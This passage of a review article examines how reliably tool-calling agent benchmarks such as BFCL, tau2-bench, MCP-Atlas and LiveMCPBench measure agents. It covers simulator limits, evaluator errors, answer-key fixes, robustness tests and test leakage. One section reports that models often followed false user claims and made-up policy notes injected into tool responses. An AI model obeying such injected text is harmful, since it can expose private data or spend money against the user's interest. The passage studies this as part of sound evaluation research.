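Real services can also ignore part of a request without saying so. Suppose an agent asks for hotels under $150, and the service drops the price limit and returns a normal-looking list that includes a $240 room. A careful agent would check the prices. *SilentProbe* (2026), which studies such failures in working APIs, points out that simulators follow the documentation, which never warns that a service will silently discard a parameter. A simulated benchmark may therefore give an agent credit for robustness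 to these failures without testing for it.

Training on real responses should help, since some of them will contain this kind of fault. But MirrorAPI's fourth preparation step removed responses that didn't fit the documentation, because poor documentation could harm the training. This filtering probably made the simulator more consistent, but it also removed examples of services that don't behave as described. A cache of unfiltered real responses would preserve such examples if somebody had recorded the right call.

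A frozen environment also can't test whether an agent copes when a tool changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests this by having agents attempt tasks across several versions of each of 123 MCP servers. Many of the updates are simulated. They are built into the benchmark, so every agent faces the same changes, whereas in ToolBench the changes depended on when an agent was tested.

### Simulators without memory

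MirrorAPI produces each response from the current call and the API's documentation. It doesn't receive the earlier calls, so if an agent books a hotel in Houston, receives a confirmation number, and then looks the booking up, MirrorAPI may return a booking in Dallas under another guest's name.

The cache has a similar problem. It stores each response under the API and arguments of the call, so the same call always gets the same response. If an agent looks up a booking, cancels it and looks it up again, the second lookup still returns the booking. The agent could then conclude that the cancellation failed and try again. This doesn't affect tasks that only read data, but it makes the virtual server unsuitable for tasks that change data. BFCL avoids the problem with hand-written services that keep track of every change.

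Giving the simulator the current data does not fully solve the problem. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the full data, the call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the data. A program then ran the code and compared the actual results with their predictions.

All seven models left the data correct at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but they got the new data entirely right for only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. Success rates were 22% to 50% for calls that changed one or two items, and no model exceeded 18% for calls that changed three to six.

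The replies were correct much more often than the data behind them. On calls that changed data, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 82% of the time but updated the data correctly only 21% of the time. In the hotel example, the simulator might correctly reply "Booking cancelled" but fail to make the room available again. The agent would see nothing wrong until a later search showed the hotel as full.

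Exact comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some of the changed values were times from the computer's clock, which no model could have predicted. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But they had more information than StableToolBench's simulators receive, so the result is still a strong reason not to rely on a language model alone to keep a benchmark's records.

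*SynthTools* (2025) gives its simulator a description of the current state of the task, so that responses can be consistent with it. *Gecko* (2026) has a separate component that updates the state after each call, and another that checks calls before the simulator answers them. In its tests with three language models, the checker caught every syntax error but only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning. It could therefore miss a hotel booking whose check-out date comes before its check-in date, and the agent might still receive a confirmation.

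The Python programs in *MCP-Persona* are a more dependable compromise. A language model writes each program once, from real examples, and the program then handles the calls and stores the changes. The programs can still contain mistakes, but these are consistent, and researchers can find and fix them.

### Going back to real tools

Some researchers prefer to avoid simulation altogether. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) argues that MCP makes this practical by providing a stable, standard way to connect to real tools, including tools that work with files on the tester's computer.

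That argument is convincing for local tools, which a tester can keep unchanged, but weaker for tools that depend on outside data. Even with a standard connection, a weather service can return new temperatures and a company can close its hotel search. Lu and colleagues built their cache for *Firefly* because MCP servers went down, limited the number of calls or returned different results over time. They also found that only 240 of roughly 3,000 servers met their requirements, which included needing no user account and keeping no memory between calls. Those 240 are easier to record and replay, but using only them leaves out the private calendars and booking systems where a wrong call can do the most harm.

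*AgentCheck* replays a recorded response when the agent makes the same call as before, and uses the real tool once the agent takes a different path. An agent that tries a new solution therefore gets a real response instead of an invented one or an automatic error. But the live calls need a service that still works, and any that book or cancel something need a test account.

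## How often do official verdicts disagree with human readers?

In a July 2026 audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with those of human experts on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. The two disagreed on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. An agent attempted each task, and the benchmark's evaluator passed or failed the run. Three annotators then read the full record of the run, up to the agent's final reply, and judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They settled disagreements among themselves by adjudication.

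The three annotators spent a total of 89 hours reading, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run. That is plenty for a single call but tight for a long conversation with many tool responses.

### Four benchmarks, four error rates

BFCL V4 supplied 200 of the tasks, and another 112 came from Sierra's tau2-bench, in which both the agent and the simulated customer can change some things, such as a phone's data setting. *MCP-Atlas*, from Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, connects agents to 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. An LLM judge checks which of the expected claims appear in the final answer. *LiveMCPBench* has 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools on 70 servers, and also uses an LLM judge.

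The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | AST matching and state checks | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| tau2-bench, retail | State check and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

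Neither fixed rules nor LLM judges agreed with human readers consistently more often. Fixed rules had the lowest and second-highest disagreement rates, and LLM judges had the other two. The gap between tau2-bench and MCP-Atlas could be due to chance, but the gap between tau2-bench and LiveMCPBench is too large for that.

Each rate also depends on the agent. Kimi-K2.6 attempted the tau2-bench tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the rest. An evaluator can only fail good runs over punctuation if the agent produces good runs, so its error rate might differ with a weaker agent. The 20% for BFCL is for MiniMax-M2.7 on those 200 tasks, and another model's rate could be much higher or lower.

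A disagreement rate doesn't measure how far a score is off, because opposite errors cancel. On tau2-bench, the evaluator failed eight runs that the experts accepted and passed three that they rejected, so the official score was five tasks, or about 4.5 points, too low. The audit gives no such split for the other three benchmarks. With 29 disagreements, LiveMCPBench's score could have been anywhere from 30 points too low to 30 points too high.

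### Where fixed rules went wrong

Of the 25 failures in a set of 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations, 20 were state mismatches. In the other five, the model made no call in a turn that needed one.

The audit doesn't report how many of the 20 mismatches were real mistakes rather than trivial differences. These 50 conversations also can't explain most of what went wrong on BFCL. Even if the experts had overturned all 25 failures, at least 15 of the 40 disagreements would still have come from runs that passed or from the other 150 tasks.

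Some of the errors the audit attributes to the evaluator are debatable. One type occurs when BFCL ends a conversation before a later step in which the agent would have corrected its mistake. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares instead of 10 and would have sold the extra 90 in the next turn. Someone who cares only about the final holdings would call this a success, but a user who briefly owned 90 unwanted shares might not. BFCL requires every turn to be correct, which is stricter but defensible.

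Failing the $708 answer because it lacked "1628" is a clearer mistake. Changing the required string to "708" would fix this case, but the check would still be fragile. An agent that wrote "$402 and $306" without adding them up would fail, while one that quoted the wrong price for flight 708 would pass.

The opposite error came from the agent that handed two returns to a human and passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. Whether or not the handover was right, the state check couldn't distinguish it from doing nothing. The original tau-bench had the same weakness. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* that it counted empty responses as successes. A trivial agent with no knowledge of the airline's ticketing rules could pass 38% of the tasks. When the right outcome is no change, an evaluator could also require the agent to look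 up the relevant booking and tell the customer why it can't help.

### The same test, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. The lowest score was 57.9% (55 of the 95 tasks) and the highest was 76.8% (73 tasks). The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The 18.9-point spread is the more striking number, but it grows with the number of runs, because each new run is another chance of an extreme score. The standard deviation is more useful, and it can be compared with what chance alone would produce. If every task has the same probability p of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation of a score on n tasks is:

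√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047

A standard deviation of 4.7 points is the most that independent variation between tasks can produce at this average score. Real tasks would normally produce less, because an agent passes some nearly every time and others almost never. If it always passed 53 tasks, always failed 16 and had an even chance on the remaining 26, the average would still be about 69%, but the standard deviation would be 2.7 points.

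The observed 5.4 points is above the limit, but with only 23 runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.6. Independent variation could therefore account for all of it, but only if the agent had a similar chance of success on nearly every task. It seems more likely that something else, such as an hour-long server outage, also shifted many verdicts together in some runs.

Whatever the cause, one run per agent is too few to compare agents reliably on this benchmark. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by about six points on average, and by more than 15 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs for each agent would reduce that one-in-20 difference from 15 points to about seven.

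The reruns can't show how much of the variation came from the judge, because each one repeated the whole test and the agent could make different tool calls each time. For every task, the evaluator then prompted a language model twice, first to list the key points a good answer should cover and then to judge the run against that list. The same run could therefore pass against a lenient list and fail against a strict one. People had written out the steps for each task, but the evaluator used these only if the model failed to produce a list.

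Separating the sources of variation would require scoring the same set of runs many times. If the key points were also fixed, any variation in the scores would come from the final judgment. Letting the model rewrite the key points each time would then show how much variation they add. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this experiment but didn't carry it out.

In StableToolBench, an LLM judge scored the same answers three times, and the results usually varied by about one point. That benchmark has eight times as many tasks, so the equivalent variation on 95 tasks would be about three points. This rough comparison suggests that variation in the judge's scoring could explain some of the 5.4 points, but not all of them.

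The audit used the default evaluator in a toolkit called OpenBench, with GPT-4.1 mini as its judge, while LiveMCPBench's own paper recommends a stronger judge. The variation, and probably the 30.5% disagreement rate, may therefore reflect this default more than the benchmark as designed. Anyone who runs the default will get the same problems, though.

### A rival benchmark with 95.5% agreement

The audit also introduces a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses fixed rules wherever a program can check the outcome and an LLM judge only for qualitative criteria. Six models attempted its 70 tasks, and the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%.

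Vaghasiya and colleagues caution that the tasks and models differ from those in the rest of the audit, so they treat the result as evidence for the design and not as a ranking of benchmarks. The 95.5% agreement rate is also less impressive than it looks beside BFCL's 80%, because the experts accepted 365 of the 420 runs. An evaluator that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time.

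Tool-Veritas did better on the errors that matter most, passing none of the 55 runs that the experts rejected. All 19 of its errors were correct runs that it marked as failures, and they were unevenly spread across the models.

| Model | Official passes | Expert passes | Correct runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
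| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-4o-mini by eight tasks (11 percentage points) in the official verdicts, but by only two tasks (three points) in the experts' verdicts. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, since there are only 70 tasks per model, but an evaluator with high overall agreement can still exaggerate the difference between two models. Testing a single agent per benchmark also isn't enough, since the table shows that the error rate on identical tasks ranged from zero to nearly 9% depending on the agent.

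The LLM judge had little effect in this test, because the rest of the evaluation rejected only two of the 348 runs that passed the fixed rules. The result is therefore mainly evidence that fixed rules work well on tasks designed for them. It doesn't show that the same approach would work on MCP-Atlas or LiveMCPBench, where the outcome is often a free-text answer.

### How far to trust the audit

The researchers have an interest in the result, because evidence that established benchmarks are unreliable strengthens the case for Tool-Veritas. Bhat, the audit's second author, has worked on MAVEN, a set of maths and physics problems. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) introduced MAVEN and promoted an agent system called CoreThink, which it also tested on established tool-calling benchmarks. These interests don't make the 92 disagreements wrong, but someone without a competing product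 should check them.

The paper also shows signs of haste. The $708 example concerns flights, so either the retail sample included airline tasks or the example is mislabeled. The whole sample can't have come from the airline set, which has only 50 tasks. Several entries in the reference list have placeholders instead of identification numbers, and the MCP-Atlas entry gives its first author the wrong first name. These errors don't directly affect the verdicts, but they make it more important to see the evidence. Vaghasiya and colleagues promised to release the run records and the corrected components, which would let others read the disputed cases.

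Careful readers also disagree with each other. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents operate websites and other software, reports that two groups of people who reviewed the same 104 cases agreed on 85.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.59. If human readers of tool-calling runs differ as often, another panel would have agreed with the evaluator on some of the 92 disagreements.

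Verdicts also depend on how much of a run the reader can see. When the researchers in the computer-use audit took away the screenshots, two LLM judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. The judges also caught fewer runs that the evaluators had wrongly failed, with one finding eight instead of 14 and the other six instead of ten. This supports the decision by Vaghasiya and colleagues to give annotators the full record rather than only the final answer.

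The computer-use audit found that 15.3% of the official failure verdicts it examined were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the evaluator had rejected a good run, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. The 15.3% isn't directly comparable to the 18.5%, because the audit covered only failures and so couldn't count wrong passes. WorkArena, which checks the state of a workplace application, had no wrong verdicts among the 24 examined, although with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 14%.

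### Correcting the answers

A wrong answer key is easier to fix than an inconsistent judge, and several groups have corrected tau-bench's answer key. In *SABER*, a study done at Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all the benchmark's airline and retail tasks. They concluded that errors had limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

In one retail task, the reference answer was to exchange a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, it included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks. In another airline task, only a booking with no checked bags counted as correct, although one with three free bags would have been equally valid.

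The simulated customer's instructions also left out a necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", and the benchmark would accept only one of them. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the same problems carried over into tau2-bench.

They released a corrected version, tau-bench Verified, and tested three models on both versions. These are averages over three runs:

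| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks after the scores were corrected. The original scores were within six points of each other, a spread that could easily be chance with 50 tasks. The corrected scores put GPT-5 ahead of Qwen3 by 20 points, a difference that is probably real and that the flawed tasks had obscured.

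Better answer keys can't explain the whole rise. If errors made 30% of the airline tasks impossible to pass, fixing them could add at most 30 points, but GPT-5 gained almost 34. The clearer instructions probably helped too, since the new version gives the agent information it previously had to ask for or guess.

The flaws could also make a new method look better than it was. SABER, a safeguard that asks the user to confirm before the agent changes any data, raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by 3.1 on the corrected ones. Asking for confirmation may have helped mainly by revealing which card the customer meant, which the corrected instructions already specify. Cuadron and colleagues write that SABER's gains are consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but their results for GPT-5 contradict this.

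Researchers at Princeton removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and their version keeps the other 26. Cuadron and colleagues considered 31 of the tasks too vague, so reviewers clearly differ on what counts as a fault. Removing tasks avoids arguments about the right answer but makes the test less precise. With 26 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about eight points, so the three highest scores on Princeton's board (83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%) are effectively tied.

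The maintainers have accepted many of the corrections. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* fixed airline, retail and telecom tasks, and Sierra credited Amazon's audit and contributions from the community, including several from Anthropic. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues appeared in July but refers to tau2-bench, so some of the errors it found may already have been fixed. BFCL's official leaderboard didn't change from April to late October 2026, so its scores don't reflect any corrections that the July audit may have prompted.

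Coding benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming agents, are broken. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on the command line, changed 28 tasks, and none remained unsolved afterward. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, contributed to 11 of those fixes.

Model developers are useful auditors because they read so many runs, but they have more reason to investigate their own model's failures than passes it was wrongly given. The corrections they prompt will therefore tend to raise scores. Finding false positives requires deliberately checking runs that passed, as in the July audit, where annotators read both passes and failures.

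Scale AI keeps half of MCP-Atlas's tasks (500) private so that developers can't tune their models to them. This also means that only Scale AI can check those tasks for wrong answers.

### Errors that the record doesn't reveal

Someone who reads the record of a run has to trust what the tools reported. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested that assumption on 34 tools from four benchmarks, all supposed to change data, by comparing each tool with its documentation. They confirmed seven defects in the tools and one flaw in how a benchmark grades its tasks.

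In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, a tool adds data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but the programmers had disabled the check. When the researchers called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 GB, billed $80 and reported success. An annotator could catch the error only by knowing the rule and remembering that the line was suspended.

To test whether the evaluator would detect the fault, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses this tool and changed each solution to suspend the line before using the tool and reactivate it afterwards. The evaluator passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the researchers had repaired it. However, they built these runs to trigger the fault, and no original reference solution adds data to a suspended line. The experiment proves that the evaluator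 can pass runs that rely on the fault, but not that any published score is wrong because of it.

A state check can also miss a fault in the tool itself, because the evaluator runs the reference calls with the same tool. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, never makes the cancelled seats available again, a fault noted in its code. The same seats are therefore missing from both copies of the database, and the states match.

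In AgentDojo, a benchmark for the security of agents, at least five of the 25 tools that change data do less than described. One cancels calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it. An agent that checks afterwards has good reason to think the cancellation failed.

In MedAgentBench, agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the tool replies that the request was "executed successfully", but nothing in the benchmark's code makes the change. The benchmark's paper discloses this, but the tool's description doesn't mention it to the agent. The evaluator relies on the success message and the contents of the request. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.3% for 12 models, therefore measure whether an agent sent the right request.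 A human reader would see the same request and message, and would probably pass the run too. An agent that reread the record to check its work would find the old data and might submit the change again.

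## Does a high score carry over to other wording, tools and formats?

A benchmark score comes from one wording of each request, one set of tools and one format. Scores usually drop when researchers change one of these but keep the task the same. Sometimes the model makes worse calls, and sometimes its calls are as good as before but no longer match the reference answers.

### Rephrased requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested nine models on 200 single-turn BFCL items. Llama 3.1 70B rephrased each request without changing its meaning, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the new versions and found no errors. In a separate test, the requests kept their original wording but came with extra, similar tools. These are the AST matching scores for eight of the models:

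| Model | Original | Rephrased request | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

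The scores published for the ninth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, are probably a copying error, because they are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't fit the percentages printed beside them.

These eight models scored 13.7 points lower on average when requests were rephrased, but much of that drop probably came from the evaluator. One original request is for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reference answer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or even "FL", which is the whole state, but not "Miami, FL". The rephrased request has "Miami,FL", so the models wrote "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong.

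Between 70% and 90% of the errors were parameter values that didn't match. If all of these were false negatives, and the same share applies to the new errors, rephrasing would have lowered the models' real accuracy by only one to four points. But some of the mismatches may have been real mistakes. Checking the rejected values by hand, or adding the missing ones to the lists and rescoring the same calls, would show how many were.

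Rephrasing also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from seventh of these eight models to second because it lost 7 points while the others lost at least 12.5. It may have understood the new wording better, or it may just tend to write values in a form that is on the lists.

Spoken requests can cause more serious errors. *BFCL Audio* has about 6,200 tasks with background noise, accents and stumbles, and even the best system's performance dropped by about 10%. If a voice assistant mishears "Austin" and books a flight to Boston, the call is wrong even if the benchmark accepts several ways of writing the correct city.

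### More tools and changed schemas

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor raised the average number of tools per item from 2.7 to 5.6. This lowered the eight models' scores by 3.5 points on average, and the new errors were mostly wrong functions or wrong values.

The evaluator may have been too strict here as well. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table, while the reference answer calls a function that looks up a single team. The researchers count this as a model error. The reference call is neater, but the user could have got the right answer from either. The researchers had removed new tools that duplicated an original one, but tools that give the same answer in a different way could have remained.

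A tool's interface can also change after a developer has built an agent around it. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) simulated this on 200 single-turn BFCL items. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to the descriptions and offered three extra tools with overlapping descriptions. The reference answers used the new parameter names, so a model didn't lose marks for following the changed schema.

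Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed 45 items that it had previously got right. All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, so a longer list of accepted values wouldn't have made them correct. The net loss was at most 22.5 points, since the changes may also have helped the model pass a few items it had previously failed.

The model could still do most of these tasks when a program checked each call and returned any errors to the model for one repair, which sometimes took two steps. This raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, sending the same prompt again without the errors raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%. How well an agent handles changed tools therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model.

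On a second benchmark, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested each type of change alone, and adding extra tools caused most of the drop in performance. They also compared their changes with 11 entries in the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the changes to descriptions and schemas, three resembled the added tools, and two were larger redesigns that the test doesn't cover. The sample is small, but it suggests that the simulated changes are realistic.

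### Names that no longer help

A model can choose a function mostly by its name rather than its description. To test for this, the 2024 paper *Hammer* replaced the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, another function-calling benchmark, with random strings. The descriptions still explained what each one did. The score of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained for function calling, fell sharply, while the score of the paper's own Hammer model fell much less.

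This is better evidence of a weakness in the model than the rephrasing test, because random names don't create new acceptable answers. But the test is extreme, since real names carry useful information and few developers would give a function a random name like `xq7f`. Hammer also had an advantage because it was trained with masked names.

A comparison on tests with ordinary names is more convincing. The researchers used Hammer's method to train a DeepSeek-Coder model with about 7 billion parameters and compared it with xLAM-7B-fc, which has a similar base model and was trained on the same 60,000 examples. On NexusRaven, a third benchmark, their model had an F1 score of 83.4 for correct functions and arguments, against 57.5 for xLAM. F1 penalises both missing and extra items. Across five tests, their model averaged 74.9 and xLAM averaged 67.7. Masking names probably helped, but Hammer's training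 also included 7,500 examples in which no function fitted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

### The format of the call

A format change can be as small as labeling the function's name `function` instead of `name` in a JSON call, which doesn't change the call's meaning. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) ran Qwen3 models on 300 BFCL items, with and without an instruction that specified the expected labels. They scored the same outputs twice, once accepting only `name` and `arguments` and once accepting equivalent labels.

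| Model | Strict score without the instruction | Effect of the instruction, strict scoring | Effect of the instruction, equivalent labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | +13.3 points | +12.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.0% | +20.3 points | −9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | +14.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | +3.0 points | −10.3 points |

The instruction fixed the 4B model's labels but made its choices of function and arguments slightly worse. Its strict score still rose sharply because the labels were now correct.

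The table also shows that strict scoring understated the 4B model's performance without the instruction by at least 29 points. The strict evaluator gave those outputs 42.0%. With the instruction, the model scored 62.3% under strict scoring, and accepting equivalent labels can only raise that. When equivalent labels were accepted, the model scored 9 points higher without the instruction than with it, so its score without the instruction must have been at least 71.3%.

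The instruction still lowered the 32B model's score by 17 points when equivalent labels were accepted. These results come from a local scorer, so scores on the official leaderboard may not be wrong by similar amounts. But they show why a researcher who reports a gain from a new prompt should also score the old outputs with the labels corrected.

*Notation Matters* made a larger change by replacing JSON with two more compact notations. TOON uses indentation and tables instead of most brackets and quotation marks, while TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it. In the first experiment, the tool schemas and results used the new notation, but the models still wrote their calls in JSON. These are the BFCL scores:

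| Model | JSON | TOON | TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |

Qwen3-32B scored almost the same with and without extended reasoning when the schemas were in JSON, but the two scores differed by 27 points when they were in TOON. No model was best in all three notations. According to the paper's summary, TRON scores were within 14 points of JSON scores. This is true of the average over four benchmarks, but that average includes a 44-point drop on BFCL.

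On StableToolBench, the solvable pass rate rose or fell by less than five points for every model after the same substitution. Those scores started much lower, between 20% and 34%, so they had less room to fall. An agent on StableToolBench can also try again after a bad call, whereas a single-turn BFCL item allows one attempt.

When the models also had to write their calls in TOON or TRON, most of them scored close to zero on items that needed several calls at once. The paper attributes this to training on JSON. Part of the drop in scores in such tests can also come from the parser. In pilot runs, Llama-4-Scout put its answers inside code fences, and two reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before the answer. The original parsers couldn't read these responses, so whole sets of runs scored zero until the researchers fixed the parsers.

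Requiring models to call tools in JSON may lower their accuracy. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) tested models that chose their tools in ordinary language instead of a structured format. Accuracy rose by 26.1 points for open models and 10.6 for leading closed ones. The method also separates choosing a tool from writing the reply, so the change of format may not explain the whole gain.

BFCL V4's test of format sensitivity doesn't count towards the overall score, so a model can rank highly even if it works well with only one prompt format. This matters most to developers who plan to use a different format, since a model's trouble with TOON doesn't affect an application that uses JSON.

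### False claims during a conversation

Users and tools sometimes supply wrong information. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 197 of BFCL's basic multi-turn conversations with false statements added. In some versions, the user claimed, confidently or tentatively, that an unsuitable operation would do the job. In another, a tool's response included a made-up policy note that conflicted with the request.

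Each model's score fell by between 10.2 and 23.4 points, or 16.9 on average, in whichever of the seven versions lowered it most. The typical loss was smaller. xLAM 2 32B, which had the best original score, fell from 80.7% to about 60%, while the smaller xLAM 2 8B fell from 77.2% to 65.5%.

Most of the failures caused by the user's false claims are probably real mistakes, because the goal and the correct result hadn't changed. The failures caused by the policy notes are more debatable, because an agent working for a company might be right to follow such a note, or at least to ask about it. BFCL's scripted user can't answer questions, though.

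The final score also reflects only part of the effect. On average, models used the suggested function 36% of the time after a confident user claim, and 28% after a tentative claim or a tool's note. Even in conversations that passed both with and without the note, models followed it 14.5% of the time. Presumably these extra calls made no difference that BFCL's checker could detect, but outside a test they could expose private data or cost money.

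How often a model follows false claims is a poor predictor of how many points it will lose. Watt Tool 8B followed confident user claims more often than Qwen3 8B (37.7% against 30.6%), but it lost fewer points in its worst case (10.2 against 14.7).

### Training on the test

BFCL's questions and reference answers are public, so a developer could include them in a model's training data by accident or on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes such a leak from training on similar examples or tuning a model to a benchmark's format. All three can raise a score, but only a leak lets the model recall the actual answers.

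The researchers looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers, even though the prompt didn't contain them.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of the maths problems in GSM8K. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and its rank dropped from first to last. This correction may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those items without the leak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so a high score doesn't have to depend on leaked answers.

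None of the 20 benchmarks tests tool calling, so these results are a reason to check BFCL but don't show that models have memorised it. The same method could be used on BFCL, with some care over similar items. All four models appeared to reproduce about 13% or 14% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, probably because its questions come in nearly identical pairs. BFCL has a similar problem, since four of its multi-turn categories reuse the same 200 conversations. Finding no reproduced questions wouldn't rule out a leak, because a model can memorise an answer without reproducing the question exactly.

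Another option is to generate new items for each test. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) does this by giving every variable a random three-digit value. A function returns the correct output only if the model supplies the exact inputs, which it must get from earlier calls. Memorised answers don't help, but such tasks test whether a model can link calls together much more than whether it understands an ordinary request.

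### Training on similar data

Many function-calling models learn from examples that look like BFCL items, with a request, a few schemas and a correct call. This is a reasonable way to teach the skill, but a model can also pick up habits that help on only some benchmarks. *Hammer* compares two function-calling models on five of them:

| Benchmark | xLAM-7B-fc | Granite-20B-FunctionCalling |
|---|---|---|
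| BFCL | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| API-Bank | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.9 | 92.7 |
| NexusRaven | 57.5 | 75.1 |

xLAM was slightly ahead on three benchmarks, including BFCL, and at least 15 points behind on the other two. The paper blames naming conventions that differ from those in a model's training data. A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Seal-Tools data with different shares of the examples masked. Heavier masking slowed its progress on Seal-Tools itself but improved its results on API-Bank.

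Gains from training can also be uneven within BFCL. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, and tested it on 240 of BFCL V4's multi-turn tasks. Its overall score rose from 23.6% to 25.5%, while its score on conversations with a missing function rose from 11.7% to 31.7%. The tasks are split evenly among four categories, so scores on the other three must have fallen by about four points on average.

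Repeating the evaluation changed the overall scores by up to 1.6 points, so Qwen's overall gain of 1.9 points is weak evidence of a general improvement. Gemma 4 E4B, another small model, gained 7.2 points overall. Its score for missing functions rose from zero to 15.6%, and its scores in the other categories rose by more than four points on average. The same training method can therefore improve one model broadly but mostly raise another's scores in some categories while lowering them in others.

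### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

*Hammer* lists nine models with both an overall BFCL score and an average over several other function-calling tests, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such a high correlation would be unlikely if BFCL measured only familiarity with its own format. However, three of the nine are Hammer models of different sizes. All the other tests also compare calls with reference answers, so this is evidence of transfer between fairly similar tests.

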